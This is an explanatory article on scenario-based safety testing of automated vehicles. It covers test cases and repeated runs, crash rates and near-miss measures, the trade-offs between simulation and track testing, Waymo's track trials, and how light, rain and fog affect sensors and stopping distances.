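# Scenario-based safety testing of automated vehicles: test conditions, repeated trials, crash rates and near-miss measures

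## What a scenario-based safety test is and the steps it follows

Scenario-based safety testing assesses how safely an automated vehicle behaves around other road users. The tester sets up an encounter that can lead to a crash, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and repeats it many times, varying the details. The vehicle's rating depends on how often it crashes and, when it does not crash, how close it came. Developers run these tests while building a vehicle, and regulators and independent laboratories use them to judge whether it is fit for public roads.

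In one such test, a driverless car approaches at 20 miles per hour, about 9 metres per second, on a closed street at dusk in the rain. A child-sized dummy on a low motorised platform moves out from the kerb 20 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach the dummy's line of travel in a little over two seconds. The tester keeps the street, the dummy's size and path, the light and the rain the same in every version of the test, and varies how far away the car is when the dummy sets off and how fast the dummy moves. Instruments record the position and speed of the car and the dummy, and the tester uses this record to work out whether they touched, how close they came, and when and how hard the car braked.

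Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran a similar test in dry weather at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site. Their child dummy rode on a robot platform low enough for a car to drive over. They could not control the car's speed, so they first measured it on the empty road (8.94 metres per second) and designed the test around that figure. A satellite positioning receiver on the car sent its location to the test system, which started the dummy moving when the car was at the planned distance. The test system sent no information to the car, which relied only on its own sensors.

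### Terms

Engineers grade driving automation in levels, and the boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for testing. Up to level 2, the system assists a driver, who must watch the traffic and step in when it fails. From level 3 upwards, the system is responsible for responding correctly, even in rare situations, as de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. A level 3 system can still ask a person to take over. At level 4, according to The Star's *UN* (2024), nobody needs to be ready to intervene quickly, at least in limited areas. An automated vehicle, then, is one whose system does the whole driving task, at least within stated conditions. The car in the Mcity dummy test was a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, which is a driver assistance system, so the result shows what the system did without the driver who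 is supposed to back it up.

The "stated conditions" are the vehicle's operational design domain: the roads, speeds, light, weather and traffic in which its developer designed it to drive itself. According to the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, only a level 5 vehicle has no such limits. Liu and colleagues defined their domain as American city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather. A vehicle with that domain should not be driving at dusk in the rain. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US road safety agency, adds that the system should be able to recognise when it is outside its domain. The fair test in the rain would then check whether the vehicle refuses to set off, or stops safely.

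A scenario is a type of encounter whose details can vary, such as a child stepping out in front of the car. A test case is a scenario with every detail fixed, such as a child stepping out at walking pace, 20 metres ahead, at dusk, in steady rain. A run is one execution of a test case. Researchers use these terms more loosely. De Gelder and colleagues reserve "scenario" for what happens on real roads and use "test scenario" for the often simplified version that a tester stages.

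A conflict is an encounter in which the road users would collide if none of them changed speed or direction. Some staged encounters involve no conflict. For example, if a dummy crosses the road and leaves the lane before the car arrives, the run provides little information about the car's ability to avoid a crash.

The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, usually miles driven. It differs from the share of test runs that end in a crash, because testers choose dangerous scenarios. To convert that share into a crash rate, they need to know how often the vehicle would meet each scenario on the road. If a vehicle crashes in one out of 100 runs of a scenario that it would meet once in 10,000 miles, that scenario contributes one crash per million miles. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*,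 extend this calculation to risk. They multiply the chance of a crash by its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then add up the products over the whole operational design domain.

### The procedure

De Gelder and colleagues break any test into four parts: a statement about the system, the test conditions, a measure, and a reference value that marks an acceptable result. In a test with a child dummy, the statement might be "this car avoids a child who steps out". The rest of the procedure supplies the conditions, measure and reference value.

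1. Choose the place. Thorn and colleagues divide the options into simulation, closed tracks and open roads. A proposed UN technical regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to use all three.
2. Choose the other road users, and decide whether they react to the vehicle or follow a fixed course. The dummy child keeps walking whatever the car does.
3. Set the light and the weather within the operational design domain, and measure both so that another tester can reproduce them.
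4. Write the test cases by choosing values for the details that vary. Include ordinary encounters as well as hard ones.
5. Write down the pass mark before the first run, so that the results cannot influence it.
6. Run each test case several times, resetting everything to the same starting state.
7. Record every crash, and for the runs without one, how close the road users came.
8. Compare the results with the pass mark.

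Evidence supports the advice in step 4 to include ordinary encounters. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90 per cent of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of extreme cases would therefore miss the circumstances of most crashes. The figure does not show that ordinary driving is riskier, because it partly reflects how much driving is ordinary.

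Pass criteria vary widely. Liu and colleagues ran each test case three times and failed the case if any run ended in a collision. One failed case meant the vehicle failed that scenario. Regulators have their own requirements, and in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

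The full process that de Gelder and colleagues describe has nine steps. It begins with recording real traffic to learn which scenarios occur and how often, and it continues after approval with monitoring of the vehicles in service. Monitoring can reveal scenarios that the testers overlooked, and these go into the next round of tests.

### Crashes and near misses

Everyone on the road cares about crashes, and a crash in a test needs little interpretation, but crashes are rare. Liu and colleagues use a figure of about three crashes per million miles for human drivers in Michigan between 2016 and 2021. Proving by ordinary driving alone that an automated vehicle does as well could take hundreds of millions of miles. Staging dangerous encounters greatly reduces the driving needed. Even so, a competent vehicle may complete every run without a collision, and its crash count would then be zero whether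 it stopped ten metres or ten centimetres short of a child.

Testers also compute surrogate safety measures, which show how close road users came to crashing when no crash occurs. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both road users keep their current speed and path. Post-encroachment time is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the other entering it. Every run yields a value, so a few dozen runs are enough to show a pattern.

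One set of simulated runs at Mcity shows that near-miss measures can flag possible danger when no crash occurs, but are only indirect evidence of it. Liu and colleagues sent Autoware, an open-source driving system, towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, in 50 test cases of three runs each. None of the 150 runs ended in a collision. In six of them, the post-encroachment time was under one second, a gap that earlier researchers had treated as a serious conflict. But the car never came nearer than 4.48 metres while the pedestrian was still in its path, a distance that suggests no problem. Both results can be true because a car at 5 metres per second, the typical speed in these runs, covers 4.48 metres in about 0.9 seconds. The two measures therefore lead to different judgements about whether those six runs were dangerous, and no crash occurred that could show which is right.

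Surrogate measures also detect excessive caution, which a count of collisions with the pedestrian would miss. In 140 of the same 150 runs, Autoware drove through at least two seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path. Liu and colleagues argue in their methodology that excessive caution is also dangerous, because a car that brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect may be hit from behind.

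### The vehicle as a black box

A tester who treats the vehicle as a black box judges it only by what it does on the road. The tester controls the scene and watches the vehicle's movements, but does not look at the software, the sensor data or the reasons for a manoeuvre.

Outside testers work without access to the vehicle's software partly because companies publish little about their systems or their own testing. This approach also lets them use the same test on any manufacturer's vehicle, and nobody can shape the test around knowledge of one design. Access to the software might help less than expected, since much of it consists of neural networks, whose millions of learned numbers can't be read like a set of rules.

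A drawback of testing the whole car is that the cause of a failure can be hard to identify. If the car brakes late for a child dummy in the rain, its camera may have missed the small figure, or its software may have detected it and wrongly predicted that it would stop at the kerb. An outside observer cannot tell which happened. Liu and colleagues compare the car's braking with the braking the situation required, which shows whether the car underreacted but not why. To look for the cause, a developer can test the perception system or the brakes separately.

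### Why identical runs can end differently

A trained network is mostly a fixed calculation that gives the same output for the same input, so Liu and colleagues go a little too far in describing the deep learning models in modern automated vehicles as inherently non-deterministic. Two runs of a test usually differ because the input differs. Raindrops land in different places on the lens, or the car arrives a few centimetres further left. Most of the time this makes no difference. But if the network is close to the threshold for classifying a shape as a child, a tiny change in input can alter the result, so that the car brakes a fraction of a second later. The car is then in a different place and its cameras record a different scene, which makes the two runs differ further. Software with hand-written rules has such thresholds too, but in a learned system nobody knows beforehand where they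 are.

Timing inside the computer adds to this, because several programs run at once and their messages do not always arrive in the same order. Some software also makes random choices by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-dispatching program that used a randomised search, so it could make different decisions on identical inputs even though its simulator was perfectly repeatable.

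The Mcity results show that repeated runs of the same test case can end differently. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware three times through each of 91 test cases involving an unprotected left turn, and report collisions in 2.56 per cent of runs, or seven out of 273. Seven is not a multiple of three, so at least one test case must have ended in a crash on some runs and not on others. Sensor noise cannot explain the difference, because the researchers bypassed the perception software and supplied the true positions of surrounding objects. The variation came from the rest of the driving software or from the simulation.

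The simulator itself may cause results to vary between runs of the same test. In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, pedestrians move at random even when the user starts each run from the same random seed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA could give inconsistent results, as *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports. One check is to run a simple scripted car through the same test case several times. If its runs also differ, the simulator is causing at least some of the variation.

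InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* reports that the testing firm AMCI found, on public roads, that Tesla's driver assistance system could handle the same scenario dozens of times and then fail without warning. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because traffic never repeats itself exactly, but it also suggests that a few successful runs are not enough to show that a vehicle is reliable. A vehicle that crashes in one run out of ten on average still has a 73 per cent chance of completing three runs without a crash.

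### Crashworthiness and faulty parts

Car buyers know a different kind of safety test, the crashworthiness test, in which a laboratory drives a car into a barrier to see how well it protects the people inside. Consumer programmes such as the New Car Assessment Program also test crash avoidance features, including automatic emergency braking, sometimes with dummies much like the one at Mcity. These tests check whether one feature works in a predefined situation. A test of an automated vehicle covers all of its driving, including whether it had already slowed down before the child appeared.

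The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. To check it, an engineer might disconnect a camera and see whether the car pulls over. Behavioural safety, as Liu and colleagues call it, concerns vehicles that are in working order but may still drive badly.

In practice, a black-box tester cannot confirm that every part is working, and a crash caused by a failing sensor looks the same from outside the vehicle as one caused by a poor driving decision. A vehicle can also fail to see a pedestrian when no part is broken, and the Commission classes such missed detections separately, as operational safety. Thorn and colleagues make component failure one of the dimensions of a test scenario, alongside the manoeuvre, the operating conditions and the objects the vehicle must respond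 to. A tester can then repeat the child-dummy case with one sensor disabled and compare the two sets of runs.

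## Choosing where to test and which road users to put around the vehicle

The choice of where to test depends mostly on which parts of the encounter have to be real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and its surroundings; the other road users; the signals that reach the sensors; the car's estimate of its own position; the car's steering, brakes and motion; and the computer with its driving software. For example, a real computer can process simulated camera images, and a real car can brake for a simulated pedestrian. Common labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" don't specify which parts are real, so a test report should state whether each part was real or simulated.

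Testers mainly use four settings. The least familiar is the vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which a real car drives on an empty track while a computer simulates the traffic around it.

| Setting | Real | Simulated or staged | What the tester can control and repeat | Failures it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | The driving software | Everything else | Nearly everything, apart from the simulator's own random variation | Any failure whose cause the models leave out, such as glare that the simulated camera does not reproduce |
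| Closed track | Car, sensors, road surface, weather | The other road users, usually dummies | The targets' speeds and paths, but not natural weather | Failures in dense traffic, in very fast crashes, or in dealing with people who react |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The car's motion, sometimes its sensors | The other road users, often everything the sensors receive | The simulated traffic | Missed detections, if the sensor signals are synthetic |
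| Public road | Everything | Nothing | The route and the time of day | Failures in dangers too rare to turn up in the distance driven |

Simulation costs less per test case than physical testing, and a developer can run many copies at once without endangering anyone. On a track, somebody has to return the car and the targets to their starting positions after every run. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests still need the track. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) used scaled-down cars in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* because full-size tests take a lot of space and money. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that success with a small car does not prove that a full-size one would behave the same way. They add that a software change can require new evidence, which is hard to gather on public roads because crashes are so rare.

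Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is useful when an encounter needs more vehicles than the tester has. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a track where simulated vehicles supplement real ones, in a proportion the tester chooses for each experiment.

A sensible plan is to run the full range of cases in simulation, repeat a sample of them on a track, and use public-road driving to look for situations that nobody thought to include. Op den Camp and de Gelder also want track and road tests both to check the simulation's models and to cover what those models leave out. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) observes that testers cannot reproduce environmental conditions on a track from one run to the next without special equipment for rain, fog and darkness.

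### Road users that follow a script and road users that react

A scripted dummy moves the same way for every car, so the results can be compared. Scripts work well for emergencies, because a real pedestrian who steps out two seconds ahead of a car would have little time to react. When cars merge or meet in a narrow street, each driver's next move depends on the other's, so scripts work badly. Testing those encounters requires either human drivers on the track, at speeds where a mistake hurts nobody, or simulated drivers that respond to the vehicle.

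Recorded traffic involves a similar compromise. *DrivIng* (2026) describes a digital copy of an 18-kilometre route, built in the CARLA simulator, that can either replay recorded drives or re-run them interactively. In a replay, the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, which is realistic only until the vehicle under test does something the recording car did not. If it brakes earlier, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives into it. An interactive re-run can avoid this false crash by letting the other drivers respond, but their responses come from a model of human behaviour, which the tester has to check.

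### Staging an encounter on a track

Anything the test car might hit has to be soft. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), part of the rulebook for Europe's new-car ratings, specifies soft targets representing an adult pedestrian, a child, a cyclist, a motorcyclist and a car. They must look realistic to cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and survive being struck without damaging the test car. Pedestrian and cyclist targets ride on low robot platforms. The protocol allows a real second car when the test car isn't expected to hit it, such as the slow car in an overtaking scenario.

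Testers use the recorded positions to determine whether the car hit a target. The protocol defines a virtual box around each target and a virtual outline around the car, and testers take the impact speed when the two meet. The platform lies outside the box, so touching the platform alone does not count as hitting the pedestrian.

Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres. Testers place a second receiver at a known point nearby, which measures the current error in the satellite signals and transmits a correction, reducing the error to a few centimetres. Euro NCAP requires position to be measured to within 3 centimetres and speed to within 0.1 km/h, at least 100 times a second.

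The tester then calculates when to start the target, working backwards from the planned point of collision. Suppose a dummy has to walk 4 metres at 5 km/h to reach the middle of the car's path. This takes about 2.9 seconds, ignoring acceleration. In that time, a car at 8.94 metres per second, the speed that Liu and colleagues measured at Mcity, covers just under 26 metres, so the control computer starts the dummy when the car is that far from the planned point of collision.

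This calculation holds only if the car keeps its speed. If it slows by about a fifth, to 7 metres per second, just after the trigger, it arrives about 0.8 seconds late. By then the dummy has walked 1.1 metres past the middle of the car's path and is roughly level with the edge of the car, so the result is a near miss or a glancing blow instead of a central impact.

Euro NCAP allows these errors in a valid run:

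| Quantity | Allowed error |
|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle under test | 0 to +1.0 km/h |
| Speed of a car or motorcycle target | ±1.0 km/h |
| Speed of a cyclist target | ±0.5 km/h |
| Speed of a pedestrian target | ±0.2 km/h |
| Sideways position of the vehicle under test, on a straight path | ±0.05 m |
| Difference in arrival time at the crossing point, for crossing cars and motorcycles | ±0.1 s |

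Two valid runs of one test case can differ noticeably even when both meet the timing limit of a tenth of a second. A target car crossing at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time, so the point where the vehicle under test strikes its side can shift by that much in either direction. The tester should therefore analyse the speeds and times that the instruments recorded rather than the planned ones.

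### When the car slows down before the conflict

Euro NCAP wrote these rules for driver assistance systems. A test driver or a robot keeps the car's speed and path within the tolerances until the emergency braking intervenes. A driverless car chooses its own speed and path, so it can disrupt the timing of the test by driving carefully.

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* reports tests of the automated driving system from Waymo, a company that operates driverless taxis. In October 2021, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put the system through nine procedures from Euro NCAP and the US road safety agency, choosing common hazards that they expected to be difficult. Most of the procedures failed to produce the intended conflict.

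In one procedure, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The dummy needs a run-up to reach the required speed, so it started to the right of the parked cars, where Waymo's sensors detected it. The car slowed before the dummy emerged. In a similar test with a cyclist, the sensors detected the target over and under the parked cars. In another procedure, the car follows a vehicle that swerves aside to reveal a stationary one. Waymo's sensors could detect the stationary vehicle over the roof of the one ahead.

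The car also slowed for reasons unrelated to the targets. It slowed near the parked cars, partly because it could not always distinguish them from cars waiting in a live lane. It also slowed for junctions in its stored map, though they played no part in the test.

To create a conflict, the testers parked two more vehicles beside the first pair in the child test and blocked the gaps underneath. They used taller vehicles to hide the cyclist and the stationary car. They covered the track's road signs and deleted a side road and a stop sign from the Waymo car's map. In the test where another car cuts in, the Waymo car coped easily with the specified gap of 7.5 metres, so they reduced it to 6 and then 3 metres. They could not make the target car brake harder than 0.5 g without losing repeatability and damaging the platform's wheels. The Waymo car touched no target in any run, before or after the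 changes.

A vehicle that slows early of its own accord has avoided the danger, and a tester should not mark it down for that. But the run then contains no emergency, so it doesn't show what the car would do if a tall van hid the child completely. Schnelle and colleagues warn that passing an unmodified test can therefore create false confidence. The tester can report the original case as "avoided before a conflict arose", along with the car's speed as it passed the target. The tester can then test the emergency response in a second case, with an obstruction that hides the target better, and report that result separately.

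An outside tester can use taller vans, cover signs and choose a stretch of track without junctions, but cannot edit the car's map without the manufacturer's help. Map changes could also be used to manipulate the test, and Schnelle and colleagues admit that even a change made in good faith could make it unfair. They suggest using the car's planned path to trigger the targets' movement. This would make the timing more repeatable, but the tester would depend on data from the company under assessment and could no longer treat the vehicle as a black box.

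All the researchers worked for Waymo, and they conclude that simulation and on-road testing, which the company already relies on, are a better basis for public safety information than track tests. Their account of why individual tests went wrong is specific enough for another laboratory to check. Their broader case against track tests deserves more caution, although one calculation supports it. They estimated the worst injury each scenario could cause if the car did nothing to avoid a crash. The cyclist scenarios had the potential for severe injury, but none of the car-to-car scenarios had a high probability of it, mainly because the targets and the site could not safely produce violent enough crashes.

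### Showing that a simulation can be trusted

A simulation that is easier than real driving can miss failures that the real car would have, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. They use the term false alarms for crashes that are caused by errors in the simulation and would never happen on a road. Engineers then spend time fixing faults that do not exist.

The UN regulation for driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, includes requirements for validated virtual testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments meet "strict credibility criteria". *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* explains that some earlier UN regulations accept virtual results if the manufacturer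 validates them against physical tests at the same facility. The platform it describes does not yet have a numerical measure of how closely the simulation matches reality.

The basic way to check a simulator is to run the same test case in it and on a track. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) sets out a procedure for manufacturers who use simulation to predict their scores. The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own track tests. Euro NCAP then picks test cases at random, the manufacturer submits its simulated results for them, and Euro NCAP runs the same cases on a track. The simulated and track results must match in at least 75 per cent of the cases in each group of scenarios. Random selection prevents the manufacturer from tuning the simulation to a few known cases.

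When a car approaches another from behind, a simulated test matches the real one if automatic braking starts at a time to collision within 0.2 seconds of the real value, the remaining distance agrees to within 1 metre, and the impact speed agrees to within 1 metre per second. The braking curves must also have a similar shape. These limits were still provisional in the 2025 text. Under them, two tests could match even if the simulated car stopped just short of the target and the real one hit it at 3.5 km/h.

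A second method starts with a real test drive. In *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, Wagner recreates the drive in simulation, compares the two, and then varies the details to produce more cases. Confidence in the simulator is highest for cases close to the recorded drive, since a good match at 30 km/h is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate at 80 km/h.

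Matched braking does not validate the sensors, which need a separate check. Euro NCAP allows simulations with "perfect perception", in which the software recognises every object as soon as a real sensor could have classified it. Such a simulation can show whether the car brakes in time for a child it has detected, but not whether it would fail to detect the child. To test that, the tester needs simulated camera images and lidar readings from the same positions as real ones. Running the detection software on both sets is better than judging how realistic the images look, because the differences people notice may not be the ones that change what the software detects.

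Op den Camp and de Gelder include models of human behaviour among the tools that a manufacturer must validate. A tester can compare simulated traffic with recordings from the same kind of road, checking how closely drivers follow, how hard they brake and how small a gap they accept when turning. The models need to reproduce unusual behaviour as well as the averages, because almost any vehicle will look safe among simulated drivers who never make mistakes. Many dangerous encounters involve someone who behaves unusually, such as a driver who looks away or a pedestrian who changes their mind halfway across.

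Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measures from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that makes camera images more realistic may therefore not show whether the test results changed. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) say it is unresolved how simulation quality affects safety claims, and offer a worked example of how to reason about it as a first step.

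### One measurement of the gap

A simulation can overstate one driving system's performance and understate another's on the same track. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found this with a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They ran the same layouts in full simulation, with the real car receiving only simulated sensor signals, and with everything real. They also used mixed reality, in which the real car senses its real surroundings with simulated objects added.

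They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other was a conventional program that located obstacles with a depth sensor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. On an easy layout neither system failed in any setting, but the harder tests gave these numbers of failures:

| Test | Everything real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated signals | Mixed reality |
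|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-sensor program, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

To find out why the depth-sensor program failed, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs, so the original failures came from how the car perceived obstacles. The simulation had hidden this weakness because its sensor signals were too clean.

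The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent further than the real one at the same throttle, and its left turns were much too tight. Putting the real car on the track removed nearly all of this error, but the camera network still failed all five runs on simulated images, so realistic sensor signals mattered more than realistic motion in these tests. The network probably failed because the researchers had trained it on real images.

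The failure counts are small. If the depth-sensor program had the same true failure rate in both settings, a split at least as uneven as four failures to none would occur by chance about one time in 13. For the camera network on the hard layout, the equivalent figure is one in 126, which is much stronger evidence. Tests of a model car indoors cannot show how large the gap would be for a full-size car in traffic, but they do show that developers cannot assume a simulator's errors will overstate the risk of failure.

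### The planned NIST testbed

*Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, last updated in April 2026, describes a testbed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning to link simulation to a real vehicle. A developer would connect its driving system to the CARLA simulator, which would send the system the state of the simulated world and receive its driving actions. The scenarios would come from US crash data and a shared scenario library, and open-source systems such as Autoware would serve as references. NIST would use its own research vehicle to check that the measures are meaningful on a real car.

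The plan has four tiers of measurement:

1. During each run, the testbed computes surrogate safety measures such as time to collision.
2. It uses these values to simulate the next moments and predict the likely outcome.
3. After the run, it simulates other actions that the vehicle could have taken, and compares the vehicle's choice with a best action as NIST defines it.
4. It compares many scenarios to find repeated weaknesses, such as a habit of braking late for cyclists.

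The third tier could distinguish a vehicle that chose well from one that was lucky. If a car swerves around a child into a lane that happens to be empty, the swerve is a success when only crashes are counted, but comparing it with the best action might show that braking was the better choice. The result depends on how NIST defines the best action, and manufacturers may dispute that definition where braking and steering would endanger different people.

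NIST calls the method black-box testing because developers would not have to reveal their algorithms. They would still have to connect their software to the simulator, so an outside laboratory could not test a car this way without the maker's cooperation. The simulator also supplies the state of the world directly, so a system could score well on its decisions about a child its real cameras would have missed.

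## Setting and varying the light and the weather

Light and weather can cause a crash by hiding another road user from the vehicle's sensors or by lengthening the vehicle's stopping distance. Testers should separate these effects where possible, because they have different remedies. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026), which reports the results of a four-year European research project, still counts bad weather among the greatest challenges for automated vehicles.

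### How each condition affects the sensors

Cameras rely on light from other sources. In the dark, a camera has to collect light for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Glare overloads part of the image and can hide a pedestrian who walks in front of a low sun or oncoming headlights. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in darkness. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, tested driver assistance systems by day and night, a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar did about equally well in both, though it was the worst performer by day, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*.

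Fog scatters light, so objects further away have less contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse has to travel through the fog to the object and back. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5 per cent of its original strength. If visibility is V metres, the share of light left after d metres is 0.05 to the power d/V. With a visibility of 100 metres and a pedestrian 50 metres away, 22 per cent of the light is left after one crossing and 5 per cent after the round trip. This is only approximate for lidar, which uses different wavelengths from the eye. In the fog-chamber tests described in Minnesota Transportation Research's *Evaluating Weather's Effects on the Accuracy of Automated Vehicles* (2022), lidar still detected objects in dense fog from further away than humans could.

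Raindrops on a windscreen distort the camera's view, and drops in the air weaken lidar pulses and reflect some of them back as false readings. Snow caused the Minnesota researchers more trouble than fog because its larger particles reflected more of the laser light. They developed a filter to remove snow from the lidar data, but filtering can't correct for the ice that built up and blocked the equipment.

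Spray is a separate problem from rain because the tyres of the car ahead throw up dirty water long after the rain has stopped, and this water can coat every sensor on the car behind. Most weather affects radar less than other sensors, as the American Automobile Association (AAA) notes in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), but radar cannot detect lane markings. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) reports that in an earlier set of track tests with five vehicles, rain and ice affected a camera-only system more consistently than systems that combined cameras with radar.

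### Stopping on a wet road

Once the brakes are fully on, a car travels v²/(2μg) before it stops. Here v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and μ is the friction coefficient, the ratio of the greatest possible braking force to the car's weight.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and takes half a second to detect a child and apply the brakes. It covers 6.7 metres in that time. With typical friction values, which vary with the tyres, the surface and the depth of water, it needs these distances:

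| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking distance | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 11.5 m | 18.2 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 18.3 m | 25.0 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 91.7 m | 98.4 m |

If the child is 20 metres ahead, the car stops 1.8 metres short on the dry road. On the wet road it hits the child at about 16 mph, although its sensors and software react just as quickly. To stop in time on the wet road, it would have to be travelling at 26 mph or less when it detected the child.

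### Describing a condition so that another tester can reproduce it

*Automated and Electric Vehicles*, a page from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reports that object detection falls by up to 50 per cent in fog. To reproduce this result, a tester would need to know how thick the fog was, which sensor was used and how far away the object was.

Published classifications provide common units. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, wrote one that the British standards body BSI issued as PAS 1883. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025, after its content had informed the international standard ISO 34503. The new PAS 1883 is a guide to applying the international standard, as BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains. ISO's standard arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy and gives a format for them that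 both people and software can read. The 2020 edition suggested these values:

| Condition | Unit | Classes | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux | Day: above 2,000; low light: 1 to 2,000; night: below 1 | Where the meter was, street lamps, headlight setting |
| Sun | Degrees above the horizon | Ahead, behind, left or right of the car | Cloud cover, time of each run |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 | Averaging time and area, drop size |
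| Fog | Metres of visibility | None given | Changes during the run |
| Falling snow | Metres of visibility | Light: above 1,000; moderate: 500 to 1,000; heavy: below 500 | Depth of snow on the road |
| Road surface | Named states | Wet, standing water, flooded, snowy, icy | Friction coefficient, temperature |

These classes can describe an operational design domain, but a test case needs numbers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested driver assistance systems under street lighting of 10 and 20 lux, both of which count as low light. A Mazda CX-5 approaching a dummy in black clothes slowed by an average of 31 per cent at 10 lux and 84 per cent at 20 lux.

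The position of the light meter matters too. Kidd and Spivey averaged readings taken 1.5 metres above the ground at each painted bar of the crosswalk. A meter lying face up on the road could give a different value from the light that falls on a pedestrian's body. Headlights also affect the result. According to Cars.com's *IIHS*, IIHS applies its night rating of a camera-based system only to models with the same headlights as the car it tested.

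Rainfall intensity can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires testers to state the time and area over which they averaged it. Ten minutes of rain at 60 millimetres per hour followed by 50 dry minutes has the same hourly average as steady rain at 10 millimetres per hour. The sun moves one degree across the sky every four minutes, so over five runs at five-minute intervals it moves five degrees between the first and the last, which can be enough to take it out of the camera's view.

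To measure road friction, the tester can brake an instrumented car as hard as possible on the test surface and divide its deceleration in m/s² by 9.81. On a wet track, the tester needs to repeat the measurement during the session because the water drains away.

### Producing darkness, rain and fog

Darkness is the easiest condition to produce. The tester needs a track away from other lights and can use portable lamps to set the level of street lighting. Low sun is harder to reproduce, because a floodlight powerful enough to dazzle a camera still doesn't light the rest of the scene as the sun does.

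In a rain or fog chamber, nozzles fill an enclosed space with water droplets, so the tester can control the weather. Few chambers are long enough for a car to approach a dummy at normal speed and brake, so they are better suited to testing what the sensors detect than to testing a whole encounter.

Artificial rain differs from natural rain even at the same intensity in millimetres per hour. Large natural drops reach about 9 metres per second, but only after falling more than 10 metres. Drops from a low nozzle fall more slowly, so more of them are in the air at once and they can interfere with lidar more. The nozzle may also produce drops of the wrong size. Artificial fog has similar problems, and its droplets settle and merge, so visibility can improve between the first run and the last. The walls of a test chamber can also reflect radar signals that would travel away on an open road.

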